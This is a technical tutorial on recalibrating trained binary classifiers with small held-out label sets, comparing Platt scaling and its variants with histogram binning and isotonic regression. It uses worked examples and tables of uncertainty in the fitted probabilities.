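# Recalibrating a trained classifier with a small held-out set: Platt scaling, histogram binning and what goes wrong when labels are few

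## What recalibration does and why it needs held-out labels

A binary classifier is a program, trained on past cases, that gives a new case a score between 0 and 1 for some outcome, such as a borrower defaulting or a scan showing a tumour. People who act on the score tend to read it as a probability, but it is often a poor one. Recalibration, or post-hoc calibration, corrects the scores after training without changing the classifier. It uses labelled cases (cases with a known outcome) that were not used in training to fit a second, much simpler function, which converts the classifier's scores into better probabilities.

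### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Write X for the description of a case, Y for its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and f(X) for the classifier's score. The classifier is calibrated when

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

that is, when the event happens in a fraction p of the cases that receive the score p, for every p in use. The everyday version is the weather forecast. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, asks that rain fall on a fraction p of the occasions when the forecast was p. If it rains on only six in ten of the days with an 80% forecast, the forecasts are overconfident at that level, however sensible each one looked in the morning. No single day can show this. Calibration is a property of groups of cases with the same score, which is why it takes a fair number of labels to check it or to correct it.

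Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct once someone has set a cut-off on the score. Ranking is how well the scores order the cases. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Accuracy and AUC don't determine whether a classifier is calibrated. For example, if all the scores of a calibrated classifier are squared, the cases stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. If the cut-off also moves from 0.5 to 0.25, the yes-or-no answers don't change either. But the cases that scored 0.8 now score 0.64, and the event still happens in 80% of them.

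*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses the example of a charity choosing which past donors to write to. A letter cost $0.68, and about 5% of the people on file gave again. The best policy is to write to a person if the probability of a gift, times its likely size, exceeds $0.68. A classifier that predicts "no" for everybody is about 95% accurate, but the charity would write to nobody and raise nothing. Even a perfect ranking by probability of giving is not enough, because the less likely of two donors may give more. The break-even probability is 6.8% for someone likely to give $10 and 1.7% for someone likely to give $40, so the charity needs each person's actual probability to compare with the threshold.

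### The calibration map

Recalibration leaves the trained classifier, or base model, unchanged. The calibration set consists of n labelled cases held out from the base model's training. The calibration map is a function g, fitted on this set, that converts a score into a probability, so a new case with description X receives g(f(X)) instead of the base model's score f(X). The map uses only the score, not X. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, that the procedure can therefore be used on any model, including one whose internals are inaccessible.

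The ideal map is the true calibration curve, g\*(s) = E[Y | f(X) = s], which gives the real frequency of the event at each score. This curve is unknown, so recalibration estimates it from n binary labels.

A parametric map converts scores to probabilities using a fixed form with a few adjustable parameters. Platt scaling, the classic example, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. A nonparametric map takes its form from the data. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals and uses the observed frequency of the event in each, while isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing curve. If an S-curve is the wrong shape, more labels won't correct the mismatch. Histogram binning can fit almost any shape, but it can also fit the noise in a small sample.

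A simple map can work because the errors of base models often follow a regular pattern. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods. Boosted trees (sums of many decision trees, each built to fix the mistakes of the last) gave scores too far from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent evidence, gave scores too close to them. Neural networks were well calibrated.

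That last finding has not always held since. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), researchers had found by 2017 that deep networks were badly overconfident, but later models trained in a single pass over very large datasets were often well calibrated again. Training on the same data many times still harms calibration. This includes fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular task, so fine-tuned models are ordinary candidates for recalibration.

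### Why the training cases cannot serve

Fitting g on the base model's training set fails, even though that set has many labelled cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain why. Suppose the base model separates its training set perfectly, so that every case without the event scores lower than every case with it. The observed frequency of the event is then 0 below some score and 1 above it. Isotonic regression reproduces this step exactly, so g outputs only 0 and 1. An S-curve fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the same step, because each increase in steepness makes the training labels more probable and the steepness therefore grows without limit.

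That map gives every new case a probability of 0 or 1. If the base model's yes-or-no answers are right on nine in ten new cases, the map assigns certainty to the wrong answer on the other one in ten. It also discards any information in the original scores about which cases were doubtful.

The harm can occur even when the classifier doesn't separate its training cases perfectly. Almost any classifier does better on its training cases than on new ones. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a map fitted on training cases gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should.

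In an experiment first published in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*) applied two S-shaped curves to boosted models. They took the parameters of one from the theory of the training procedure, which required no extra labels, and fitted the other to cases left out of training. With boosted stumps, which are trees of a single split and usually too simple to separate a training set, the two curves did about equally well. Average log loss over eight problems (a penalty for bad probabilities, defined below) fell from 0.607 to 0.469 with the theoretical curve and to 0.464 with the fitted one. With full trees, which can separate most training sets, the theoretical curve raised the loss from 0.484 to 0.560, while the fitted curve cut it to 0.380. Training had driven the scores to extremes that new cases did not bear out. The same mechanism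 causes trouble when g is fitted on the training set, although this experiment did not test that directly.

Recalibration sometimes works without held-out labels. Zadrozny and Elkan fitted their bins on the same 95,412 cases that had trained their naive Bayes classifier. The classifier used only seven fields, which left it so little room to overfit that its squared error was almost the same on training and test cases. For most learning methods, they advise splitting the data.

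Cross-validation allows every labelled case to be used for both training and recalibration. The data are split into three parts, and each part is scored by a model trained on the other two. The recalibration function g is then fitted to the pooled scores, all of which come from models that had not seen the cases they scored. This requires training the model several times, so someone who has received a finished model from elsewhere can't use it.

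### Scoring a probability

The most direct measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, over cases, between the score and the true frequency at that score:

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

In an example from *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021), a model outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the other 10%. The event happens in 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and weighting them by group size gives an ECE of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. In practice the true frequencies are unknown, and the usual binned estimates of ECE are biased.

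The Brier score and log loss avoid that difficulty because each labelled case contributes its own penalty. The Brier score is the average of (f(X) − Y)². (Some authors, Zadrozny and Elkan among them, add up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles it.) Log loss is the average of −log f(X) over cases where the event happens and −log(1 − f(X)) over cases where it does not. Both reward true probabilities. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier penalty is

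q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. Log loss has its minimum at the same place, but it punishes extremes far more: one forecast of 0 for an event that happens makes the whole average infinite. Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main measure in *CalArena* for that reason.

The same identity splits the loss of a whole classifier. Put the true frequency at each score, C = g\*(f(X)), in the place of q, put f(X) in the place of p, and average over cases:

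Brier score = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is refinement error, the loss that would remain if every score were replaced by the true frequency. It is small when the scores sort cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens. Forecasters call this ability to separate cases refinement. Log loss splits the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C and f(X) as the first term and the entropy of C as the second. Bröcker proved the general version for any strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities minimise) and any finite number of outcomes.

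A calibration map can lower only the first term, because no function of the score can recover information that the base model lost when it compressed X into that score (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*). But if g returns the same probability for scores that had different event rates, it merges groups that the base model had separated, which raises refinement error. A strictly increasing g merges no scores and preserves their ranking.

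Since recalibration cannot improve refinement, any fall in expected Brier score after it must come from better calibration. This does not hold when comparing two different base models. According to scikit-learn's guide, the model with the lower Brier score may be the worse calibrated of the two if it is much better at distinguishing cases.

### The constant predictor

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. As Bröcker observes, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast gives no information about that particular day. Any classifier can be calibrated the same way, by ignoring the score and returning the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event happens. In the example from Gupta and Ramdas, the base rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33.

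| Predictor | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.2 or 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.653 |
| Constant (0.33 for everyone) | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.634 |
| Base model with ideal map (0.3 or 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.617 |

The constant and the ideal map are equally good by ECE, but the ideal map has a better Brier score and log loss. By both of those measures, the constant also beats the uncorrected base model. The base model's scores carry real information, but they are so distorted that a user would do better to ignore them than to take them at face value. The scores in this example carry rather little information, and a constant forecast can lose more when there is more to ignore. For two equally common groups with event rates of 0.9 and 0.1, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado calculate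 that a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the groups.

The charity's data follow the pattern of the table. On the 96,367 test records, raw naive Bayes scores earned a profit of $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everybody. Assigning everyone the base rate earned $12,252, because letters then went only to people whose predicted gift was above about $13. Naive Bayes after binning earned $14,642. The Brier scores (halved, to match the definition above) follow the same order but are very close, at 0.0506 for raw naive Bayes, 0.0480 for the base rate and 0.0476 after binning. This is one dataset with one fixed split, so the exact amounts mean little. Still, binned naive Bayes earned $2,390 more than the base rate with a Brier score only 0.0004 lower, so small improvements in the loss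 may still matter.

### Why labels are few

Cases in the calibration set can't be used for training. Zadrozny and Elkan suggest giving the classifier the larger share because it has many more parameters to set, and practice has followed them. For example, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten methods, training each model on 4,000 cases and calibrating it on 1,000.

Labels can also be scarce for reasons unrelated to splitting the data. The method assumes that the calibration cases come from the population the model will score, though Gupta and Ramdas assume little else. A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere has a new population of patients, so it can't use the old hospital's labels and starts with none. Each new label may require a specialist's time or a year's wait to learn the patient's outcome.

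When the event is rare, a calibration set is less informative than its size suggests because few of its labels are positive. At the charity's rate of 5%, a set of 500 contains about 25 donors. A set of 50 contains two or three on average and has about an 8% chance of containing none, in which case every observed frequency is zero.

For an event that happens in about 30% of cases, the standard error of the estimated overall frequency is 6.5 percentage points with 50 labels, 2 points with 500, and about 0.65 points with 5,000. The constant predictor needs only that frequency. A calibration map has to recover a whole curve from the same labels, and no finite number of them will make it exact. How much of the curve can 50, 500 or 5,000 labels recover, and how many are needed before binning works better than fitting a curve with two parameters?

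## Platt scaling and other fitted curves

John Platt devised the best-known parametric map in 1999 for support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM's score can be any positive or negative number. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary between the classes. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve to turn this score into a probability. A fairly small calibration set is enough to fit the curve's two parameters, but very few labels leave both uncertain. For some base models, no choice of parameters gives the right curve.

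### Platt's procedure

The method in Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999) has four steps:

1. Keep some labelled cases, for example 30% of them, out of the SVM's training. Record the trained SVM's score s for each of these. (Three-part cross-validation is the alternative.)
2. Count the positive cases, N+, and the negative cases, N−. Replace every label of 1 with the target (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) and every label of 0 with the target 1/(N− + 2).
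3. Find the numbers A and B that minimise the log loss against these targets. This is the sum over the calibration set of −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where t is the target and p = 1/(1 + exp(As + B)).
4. Put the score of each new case into the same formula for p.

A is negative when the event is more common at higher scores. The curve passes through 0.5 at s = −B/A, where its slope is −A/4. If step 3 used labels of 0 and 1 instead of the targets, it would be ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the A and B that make the observed labels most probable.

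For SVMs, another reason to use held-out cases is that training gives some training cases a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new cases don't follow that pattern.

Platt based the S-shaped curve on the scores he observed. Earlier researchers had fitted a bell curve (a normal distribution) to the scores of each class and combined the two by Bayes' rule. Platt objected that real scores were often far from normal. Also, if the two bell curves have different widths, the resulting probability can fall as the score rises. In the SVM scores he examined, the density of each class looked exponential. If the density of positive cases is proportional to exp(us) and that of negative cases to exp(−vs), their ratio is proportional to exp((u + v)s). The log odds of a positive case are then a straight line in s, so the probability follows an S-curve.

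*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that this curve, which is exact for exponential densities, is also exact for two bell curves of equal width. Its steepness is then the distance between their centres divided by their common variance. The curve depends on the ratio of the two densities, and many pairs of distributions have the same ratio.

### What the smoothed targets do

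With 3 positive and 7 negative cases, the targets are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/9 ≈ 0.111. They follow Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, someone who starts with no opinion about a success rate should estimate it at 0.8 after three successes in three trials, and at 0.111 after seven failures in seven trials.

The smoothed targets matter most when the scores separate the calibration set perfectly, which happens easily with ten cases. Suppose all 3 positives score 1 and all 7 negatives score −1. With plain labels, the curve would steepen without limit, as it can on a base model's own training cases, because each increase in steepness lowers the loss. With B = 0, the total log loss is 3.13 at A = −1, 0.067 at A = −5 and 0.0005 at A = −10. With the smoothed targets, the loss is smallest when the curve passes through 0.8 at s = 1 and 0.111 at s = −1. The log odds at these points are log 4 =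 1.39 and −log 8 = −2.08, so A = −1.73 and B = 0.35. A new case with a score of 1 then gets a probability of 80%, whereas plain labels would have given near certainty from three cases.

*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) proves that this works for any arrangement of scores. If two calibration cases have different scores and A or B grows without limit in magnitude, the log odds of at least one case do too, and its probability approaches 0 or 1. Because its target lies strictly between 0 and 1, its loss grows without limit, so the best A and B must be finite.

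The restraint weakens as the number of labels grows. In the two-score example, the fitted log odds of the two groups differ by log((N+ + 1)(N− + 1)), which is 3.5 for 3 positives and 7 negatives. With 50 of each, the difference is 7.9 and the fitted probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02.

Smoothing also shifts the average probability. At the best fit, the average p over the calibration set equals the average target, which differs slightly from the observed frequency. With 5 positives in 100 cases, the average target is 5.3%, so the shift is small. With 1 positive in 50, it is 3.3%, against an observed 2%. With no positives in 50, every target is 1/52, and the fitted map is a constant 1.9%. This estimate is crude, but it is better than zero for the charity with 50 labels and no donors among them.

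Current practice varies on whether to smooth the targets. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents smoothing as an option. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) fits the curve to unsmoothed labels, and this fit has no finite solution when the scores perfectly separate the two classes in the calibration set. When labels are few, it is worth checking which version the software uses.

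### Fitting the curve reliably

Platt's published pseudocode often had trouble finding the two parameters, A and B. Lin and colleagues found that it added up the loss using the last case's target for every case, and that its search method was not guaranteed to reach the minimum. It also computed 1 − p by subtraction, which fails when p is very close to 1. For s = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the true value of 1 − p is about 10⁻²⁸, but the subtraction gives 0 in double precision. The next step takes the logarithm of this result, and Platt's code used −200 in place of the logarithm of 0.

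The repair begins with algebra. The loss for one case can also take either of these forms:

t(As + B) + log(1 + exp(−As − B)) or (t − 1)(As + B) + log(1 + exp(As + B)).

Using the first when As + B is at least 0 and the second otherwise avoids both the subtraction and the overflow. Lin and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex, so it has no false minima, and that its minimum is unique if the calibration set contains at least two different scores. A standard Newton search, which halves any step that doesn't reduce the loss enough, therefore always reaches the minimum.

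"A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines" compares Platt's program with a new version on 110 fits for each of two datasets, after correcting the error with the targets. The results were the same on the first dataset. On the second, Platt's program produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit and sometimes stopped at a poor solution, while the new version had no errors. The new version has been part of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, since version 2.6.

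Temperature scaling, a one-parameter method described below, had a similar problem. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, report that the method's original implementation often failed to converge. Over 2,184 experiments with binary classifiers, that implementation raised the Brier score by 0.0063 on average, while a correct fit of the same formula lowered it by 0.0018. Its developers have since fixed the fault, but older comparisons that used their code may understate how well temperature scaling works.

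### How uncertain the fit is with few labels

Even if the optimizer finds the best-fitting curve, a different calibration set would give a different curve. The Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine a parameter, and it equals the curvature of the log loss at its minimum. The variance of the estimate is approximately the inverse of this information.

In Platt scaling, a case with predicted probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the intercept B. If the slope is already known and 5 of 100 cases are positive, the total is about 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, so the standard error of B is 1/√4.75 = 0.46 in log odds. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.90, either way, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.5. The interval around the 5% estimate therefore runs from 2.1% to 11.5%. Five positives is few for the normal approximation used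 here, but the exact binomial interval, 1.6% to 11.3%, is similar.

For a rare event, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the information is roughly the number of positive cases, and adding negatives barely reduces the standard error. With 5 positives, increasing the total from 100 cases to 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.45.

The slope is uncertain too, and this matters more for scores far from the bulk of the data. Let W be the sum of p(1 − p) over the calibration set, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the scores, with each case weighted by its p(1 − p). Inverting the information matrix gives the variance of the fitted log odds at a score s:

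1/W + (s − m)²/(Wv).

At two standard deviations from the mean, the variance is five times its value at the mean. The table applies the formula to an event that occurs in 5% of cases. It assumes that the scores are logits with a standard deviation of 1, that the true curve has a slope of 1 and passes through 5% at the mean, and that W is 4.75 per hundred cases.

| Calibration cases | Positive cases | 95% range where the true probability is 5% | 95% range where it is 28% (two standard deviations higher) |
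|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.1% to 11.5% | 5% to 74% |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% | 14% to 49% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4.4% to 5.6% | 23% to 34% |

The high scores in the last column are often the ones people act on, but a curve fitted to 100 labels gives almost no information about them. These ranges are also slightly too narrow, because W is smaller when the probabilities vary from case to case than when they are all equal.

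A badly estimated slope can have the wrong sign, which reverses the base model's ranking. With 5 positives in 100 cases and the same assumptions, the chance of this is between 1% and 2%. If the scores are less informative, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance rises to about one in seven. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* rules out a reversal by allowing only positive slopes.

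*Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026), a study of models that diagnose cold-related disorders, reports that Platt scaling reduced the estimated ECE for the three largest diagnoses, which had 50 to 144 cases each, but increased it for ten of the eleven diagnoses with fewer than 40 cases. The study attributes the increases to the small number of positive examples. That may not be the whole explanation, because the errors after scaling rise steadily as the classes shrink, from 0.026 for the class with 38 cases to 0.045 for the two with 8. Random fitting errors would be unlikely to produce such a steady trend, so there is probably also some systematic bias against small classes.

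### When the curve has the wrong shape

More labels reduce the variance but not the error from a curve of the wrong shape, which is called misspecification. Kull and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical naive Bayes classifier that receives k copies of one feature, whose value x is already a calibrated probability. The classifier counts every copy as separate evidence, which raises the odds to the power k. With three copies, a true probability of 0.8 (odds of 4) becomes a score of 0.985 (odds of 64).

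The right correction divides the logit of the score by three. Plotted against the score, this correction is steep at the ends and flat in the middle. Platt's curve has the opposite shape, so fitting it directly to such scores must fail. The third column of the table shows a Platt curve applied to the raw score and set to be correct at 0.5 and 0.8.

| True probability | Naive Bayes score | Platt curve on the score | Platt curve on the logit of the score |
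|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.771 | 0.685 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.807 | 0.95 |

The last two scores differ by only 0.015, but the true probabilities differ by 0.15. A curve on the raw score would need to be very steep there to match both probabilities, which would make it badly wrong everywhere else. The two scores are far apart on the logit scale, where a Platt curve with A = −1/3 and B = 0 gives the true probabilities exactly.

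The choice of scale matters even when the base model is already calibrated, so that the ideal map is the identity, which leaves each probability unchanged. No Platt curve on raw probabilities is the identity, so fitting one makes a calibrated model worse. For example, the curve that matches the identity in value and slope at 0.5 turns a correct 1% into 12%. On logits, setting A = −1 and B = 0 gives the identity exactly.

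In 2017, Kull and colleagues tested the version of Platt scaling that uses raw probabilities on 41 datasets. With one form of AdaBoost, a boosting method whose scores were too extreme, Platt scaling lowered the log loss on all 19 datasets with fewer than 800 cases but raised it on nine of the ten with more than 4,000. The curve's shape was probably no more accurate on the small datasets, but the uncorrected scores there were often so bad that even a curve of the wrong shape improved them. On one small dataset, the uncorrected log loss was 0.94, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.69. On the large datasets, the scores were already good, and the error from the wrong shape outweighed the benefit of the correction.

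Those results are nearly a decade old, but newer experiments support the main point. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that fitting a Platt curve to raw probabilities made classical models for tabular data worse overall, while fitting it to logits was among the best methods for binary classifiers. They say scikit-learn implements the raw version. A user whose classifier outputs probabilities should therefore convert them to logits before fitting the curve.

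### Relatives with more or fewer parameters

When the input is a logit, several other methods are variations on Platt's formula. Below, s is the base model's probability, z is its logit, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For K classes, z is instead the list of the K log probabilities, and softmax exponentiates each entry and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

| Map | Formula | Parameters |
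|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T), or softmax(z/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling on logits | σ(az + b) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c) | 3 |
| Quadratic scaling | σ(qz² + az + b) | 3 |
| Vector scaling | softmax(a_k z_k + b_k), with its own a_k and b_k for each class k | 2K (20 for 10 classes, 200 for 100) |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Mz + b), with M a K × K matrix | K(K + 1) (110 for 10 classes, 10,100 for 100) |

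Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This suits a model that is overconfident in both directions, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) concluded that it was often the most effective method for the neural networks of the time. But in the binary case a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. If the event has become rarer since training, so that the true odds are half the stated odds at every score, a score of 0.5 should become 0.33. Platt scaling can make that change because it also fits an intercept.

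Kull and colleagues proposed beta calibration, which adjusts the two ends of the score scale separately. The term a log s has the larger effect near 0, and the term b log(1 − s) has the larger effect near 1. The method can therefore correct a model that is overconfident when it predicts the event but not when it predicts its absence. When a and b are equal, it is the same as Platt scaling on logits. If the event is rare, a small calibration set may contain hardly any scores near 1, which leaves b almost undetermined.

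Quadratic scaling uses the model Platt had rejected, two bell curves of different widths. Berta and colleagues show that if the logits are normally distributed in each class, with variance V₁ for positive cases and V₀ for negative ones, the true log odds are a quadratic function of z. The coefficient of z² is 1/(2V₀) − 1/(2V₁), which is zero only if the variances are equal, so Platt scaling on logits can be misspecified even in this simple setting. Platt's objection still applies, because a quadratic eventually changes direction and can give a higher score a lower probability. Nevertheless, quadratic scaling had the best average Brier score and log loss in Berta and colleagues' 2,184 binary experiments. Its advantage appeared with larger calibration sets, while with small ones the one-, two- and three-parameter maps performed about equally well.

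A straight line fitted to the raw probabilities also has two parameters. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses one to help estimate population averages from a few labels and many model predictions. It argues that a line can be more stable than nonparametric maps when labels are few, though it can't correct a curved error. A line can leave already calibrated probabilities unchanged, but it can also give values below 0 or above 1, which makes it less suitable for individual probabilities.

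As the number of classes grows, the number of parameters can grow faster than the number of labels. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept. Matrix scaling also lets each class's probability affect every other class's probability, which could help if a model regularly mistakes cats for dogs. With K classes, matrix scaling has K + 1 parameters per class. For 100 classes and 5,000 labels, each class has 101 parameters and an average of 50 labelled examples.

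Berta and colleagues tested both methods, with no penalty on the parameters, on five neural networks trained on photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, matrix scaling reduced the log loss for all five networks, but for four of them the reduction was slightly smaller than with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the log loss by between 0.13 and 0.96, while matrix scaling raised it by between 8 and 38. A forecaster who always gave the true class a probability of about 10⁻¹³ would have an average loss of 30. The likely cause is the separation problem again. With so many parameters, the map can fit the calibration labels almost perfectly, so its coefficients grow very large and it assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong class on many new images.

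Vector scaling can overfit too. On ImageNet, where 1,000 classes give it 2,000 parameters, it reduced one network's log loss by 0.015, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling, and slightly increased another network's log loss. The outcome depends on regularization as well as the number of parameters. When Berta and colleagues added penalties that pull the map toward the identity, matrix scaling beat temperature scaling on all five CIFAR-100 networks.

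## Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning and isotonic regression are nonparametric methods. They count cases instead of fitting a formula, which avoids the risk of a wrongly shaped curve. Both estimate a new case's probability as the fraction of calibration cases with nearby scores in which the event happened, but they differ in how they group the scores.

### The procedure

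Zadrozny and Elkan published histogram binning in 2001. It has four steps:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into B groups of equal size, called bins, and record the scores at which one bin ends and the next begins.
3. In each bin, divide the number of positive cases by the number of cases.
4. Give each new case the result for the bin that contains its score.

A bin with 3 positives among 10 cases therefore assigns a probability of 0.3 to every new case that falls in it. Histogram binning involves no optimisation, so it avoids the numerical problems that affected Platt's program. But it still has to estimate B probabilities, one for each bin, using only n/B cases for each.

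Zadrozny and Elkan divided the charity's 95,412 cases into ten bins. Each bin held about 9,500 people, of whom nearly 500 on average were donors. They used few bins because an average over more cases is less noisy. This loses detail, since ten bins can give at most ten different probabilities.

The same held-out cases determine both the bin edges and the average label in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas proved that using the data twice in this way does little harm.

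### Equal-mass and equal-width bins

This procedure uses equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of calibration cases, give or take one. The common alternative is equal-width bins, which run from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, however many cases each contains.

The difference is large when the event is rare. Suppose 85 of 100 calibration cases score below 0.1, ten score between 0.1 and 0.2, four score between 0.2 and 0.3, and one scores 0.45. With ten equal-width bins, the first bin has plenty of cases but gives all 85 the same probability. The bin from 0.4 to 0.5 has a single case, so its estimate is either 0 or 1. The other six bins above 0.3 are empty.

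The map still needs a value for empty bins, and Berta and colleagues use the overall rate of the event in the calibration set. If that rate is 5%, a new case whose score of 0.9 falls in an empty bin gets a probability of 5%. A case with a score of 0.25 gets 25% if one of the four calibration cases in its bin was positive. The correction then reverses the base model's ranking of the two cases, at the scores that matter most.

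With equal-mass bins, each average comes from ten cases, which limits its noise, and no bin is empty. But the top bin must cover a wide range of scores to include ten cases. In this example it starts somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 and ends at 1, so scores of 0.2 and 0.9 get the same probability. Equal-width bins limit the range of scores each average represents, but not the noise in it. With few labels, noise is usually the more urgent problem, so equal-mass bins are the safer choice.

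Tied scores make it harder to divide cases into equal-sized bins. For example, a small decision tree may give 40 of 100 cases the same low score. With ten bins, the edges of the first four then all fall on that score. Splitting the tied cases between bins would give cases with identical scores different probabilities, so Berta and colleagues merge the duplicate edges, leaving one bin of 40 cases and six bins of 10.

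### The noise in a small bin

If the true rate of the event in a bin is θ and the bin holds m cases, the observed share of positives has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/m). With 100 labels and ten equal-mass bins, m is 10, so the standard error is 0.16 for a true rate of 0.5. The observed share in such a bin will be 0.3 or less, or 0.7 or more, about one time in three.

Low rates have smaller standard errors, but a small bin may then contain no positives and predict 0. If the true rate is 0.1, a bin of ten cases has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of containing none. A single later positive in that bin makes the average log loss infinite, and the chance of at least one among the bin's next 30 cases is 96%.

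| Calibration cases | Cases in each of ten bins | Standard error, true rate 0.5 | Standard error, true rate 0.1 | Chance of no positives, true rate 0.1 | Chance of no positives, true rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.095 | 35% | 90% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.013 | below 0.001% | 0.7% |

When the event is rare, some bins are certain to predict 0. At the charity's rate, 100 labels contain about five donors, who can fall in at most five of the ten bins, leaving at least half with a prediction of 0. The charity would never write to anyone in those bins, however large the likely gift, so it would collect no new labels to correct the mistake. Pulling each bin's average toward the overall rate prevents exact zeros, but the original procedure doesn't do this.

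The Brier score stays finite, so it is a more useful measure of the error that noise adds. Noise in a bin adds θ(1 − θ)/m to the expected score for cases in that bin. If the true rates in the ten bins are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the average addition is 0.017 with 100 labels, 0.0034 with 500 and 0.0003 with 5,000. The two-score base model in the earlier comparison with a constant predictor had a squared calibration error of 0.013. With 100 labels, ten bins could therefore add more error than they remove, even from a badly distorted model.

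### Lost ranking and sudden jumps

Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same probability, so it discards the base model's ranking of those cases. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) proved in *Binary Classifier Calibration* that with B bins, the resulting loss of AUC is at most of order 1/B.

With B equal-mass bins, a random positive case and a random negative one land in the same bin with probability at most 1/B. Their scores are then tied, and the AUC counts a tie as half a correct ordering. If the base model had ordered every such pair correctly, these ties would lower the AUC by at most 1/(2B). With ten bins the loss from ties is therefore at most 0.05, and usually less, because no real model orders all the close pairs correctly.

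That calculation assumes that the bin averages come out in the right order, but with few labels they often don't. If two neighbouring bins of ten cases each have true rates of 0.5 and 0.6, there is a 25% chance that the lower bin contains more positives than the higher one. The map then ranks every case in the lower bin above every case in the higher one. More bins reduce the loss from ties but make these reversals more common.

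The output also jumps at the bin edges. If one bin has 2 positives in 10 cases and the next has 5 in 10, two people whose scores differ by a thousandth can get probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Nothing about the two people justifies the difference, but they would fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold of 0.3. Where the jump occurs depends largely on which cases happened to be in the calibration set.

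### Isotonic regression

Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) proposed a second method, which needs only a classifier that ranks the cases. Isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all the functions g that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one that minimises the squared error on the calibration set:

Σ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², subject to g(s) ≤ g(t) whenever s < t.

Here sᵢ is the score of calibration case i and yᵢ is its label. Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a number of bins. The pool adjacent violators algorithm, published in 1955, finds the solution. It starts with each case in its own block and uses the case's label as the block's value. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and sets the new block's value to the share of positives among its cases. It stops when no block has a higher value than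 the next.

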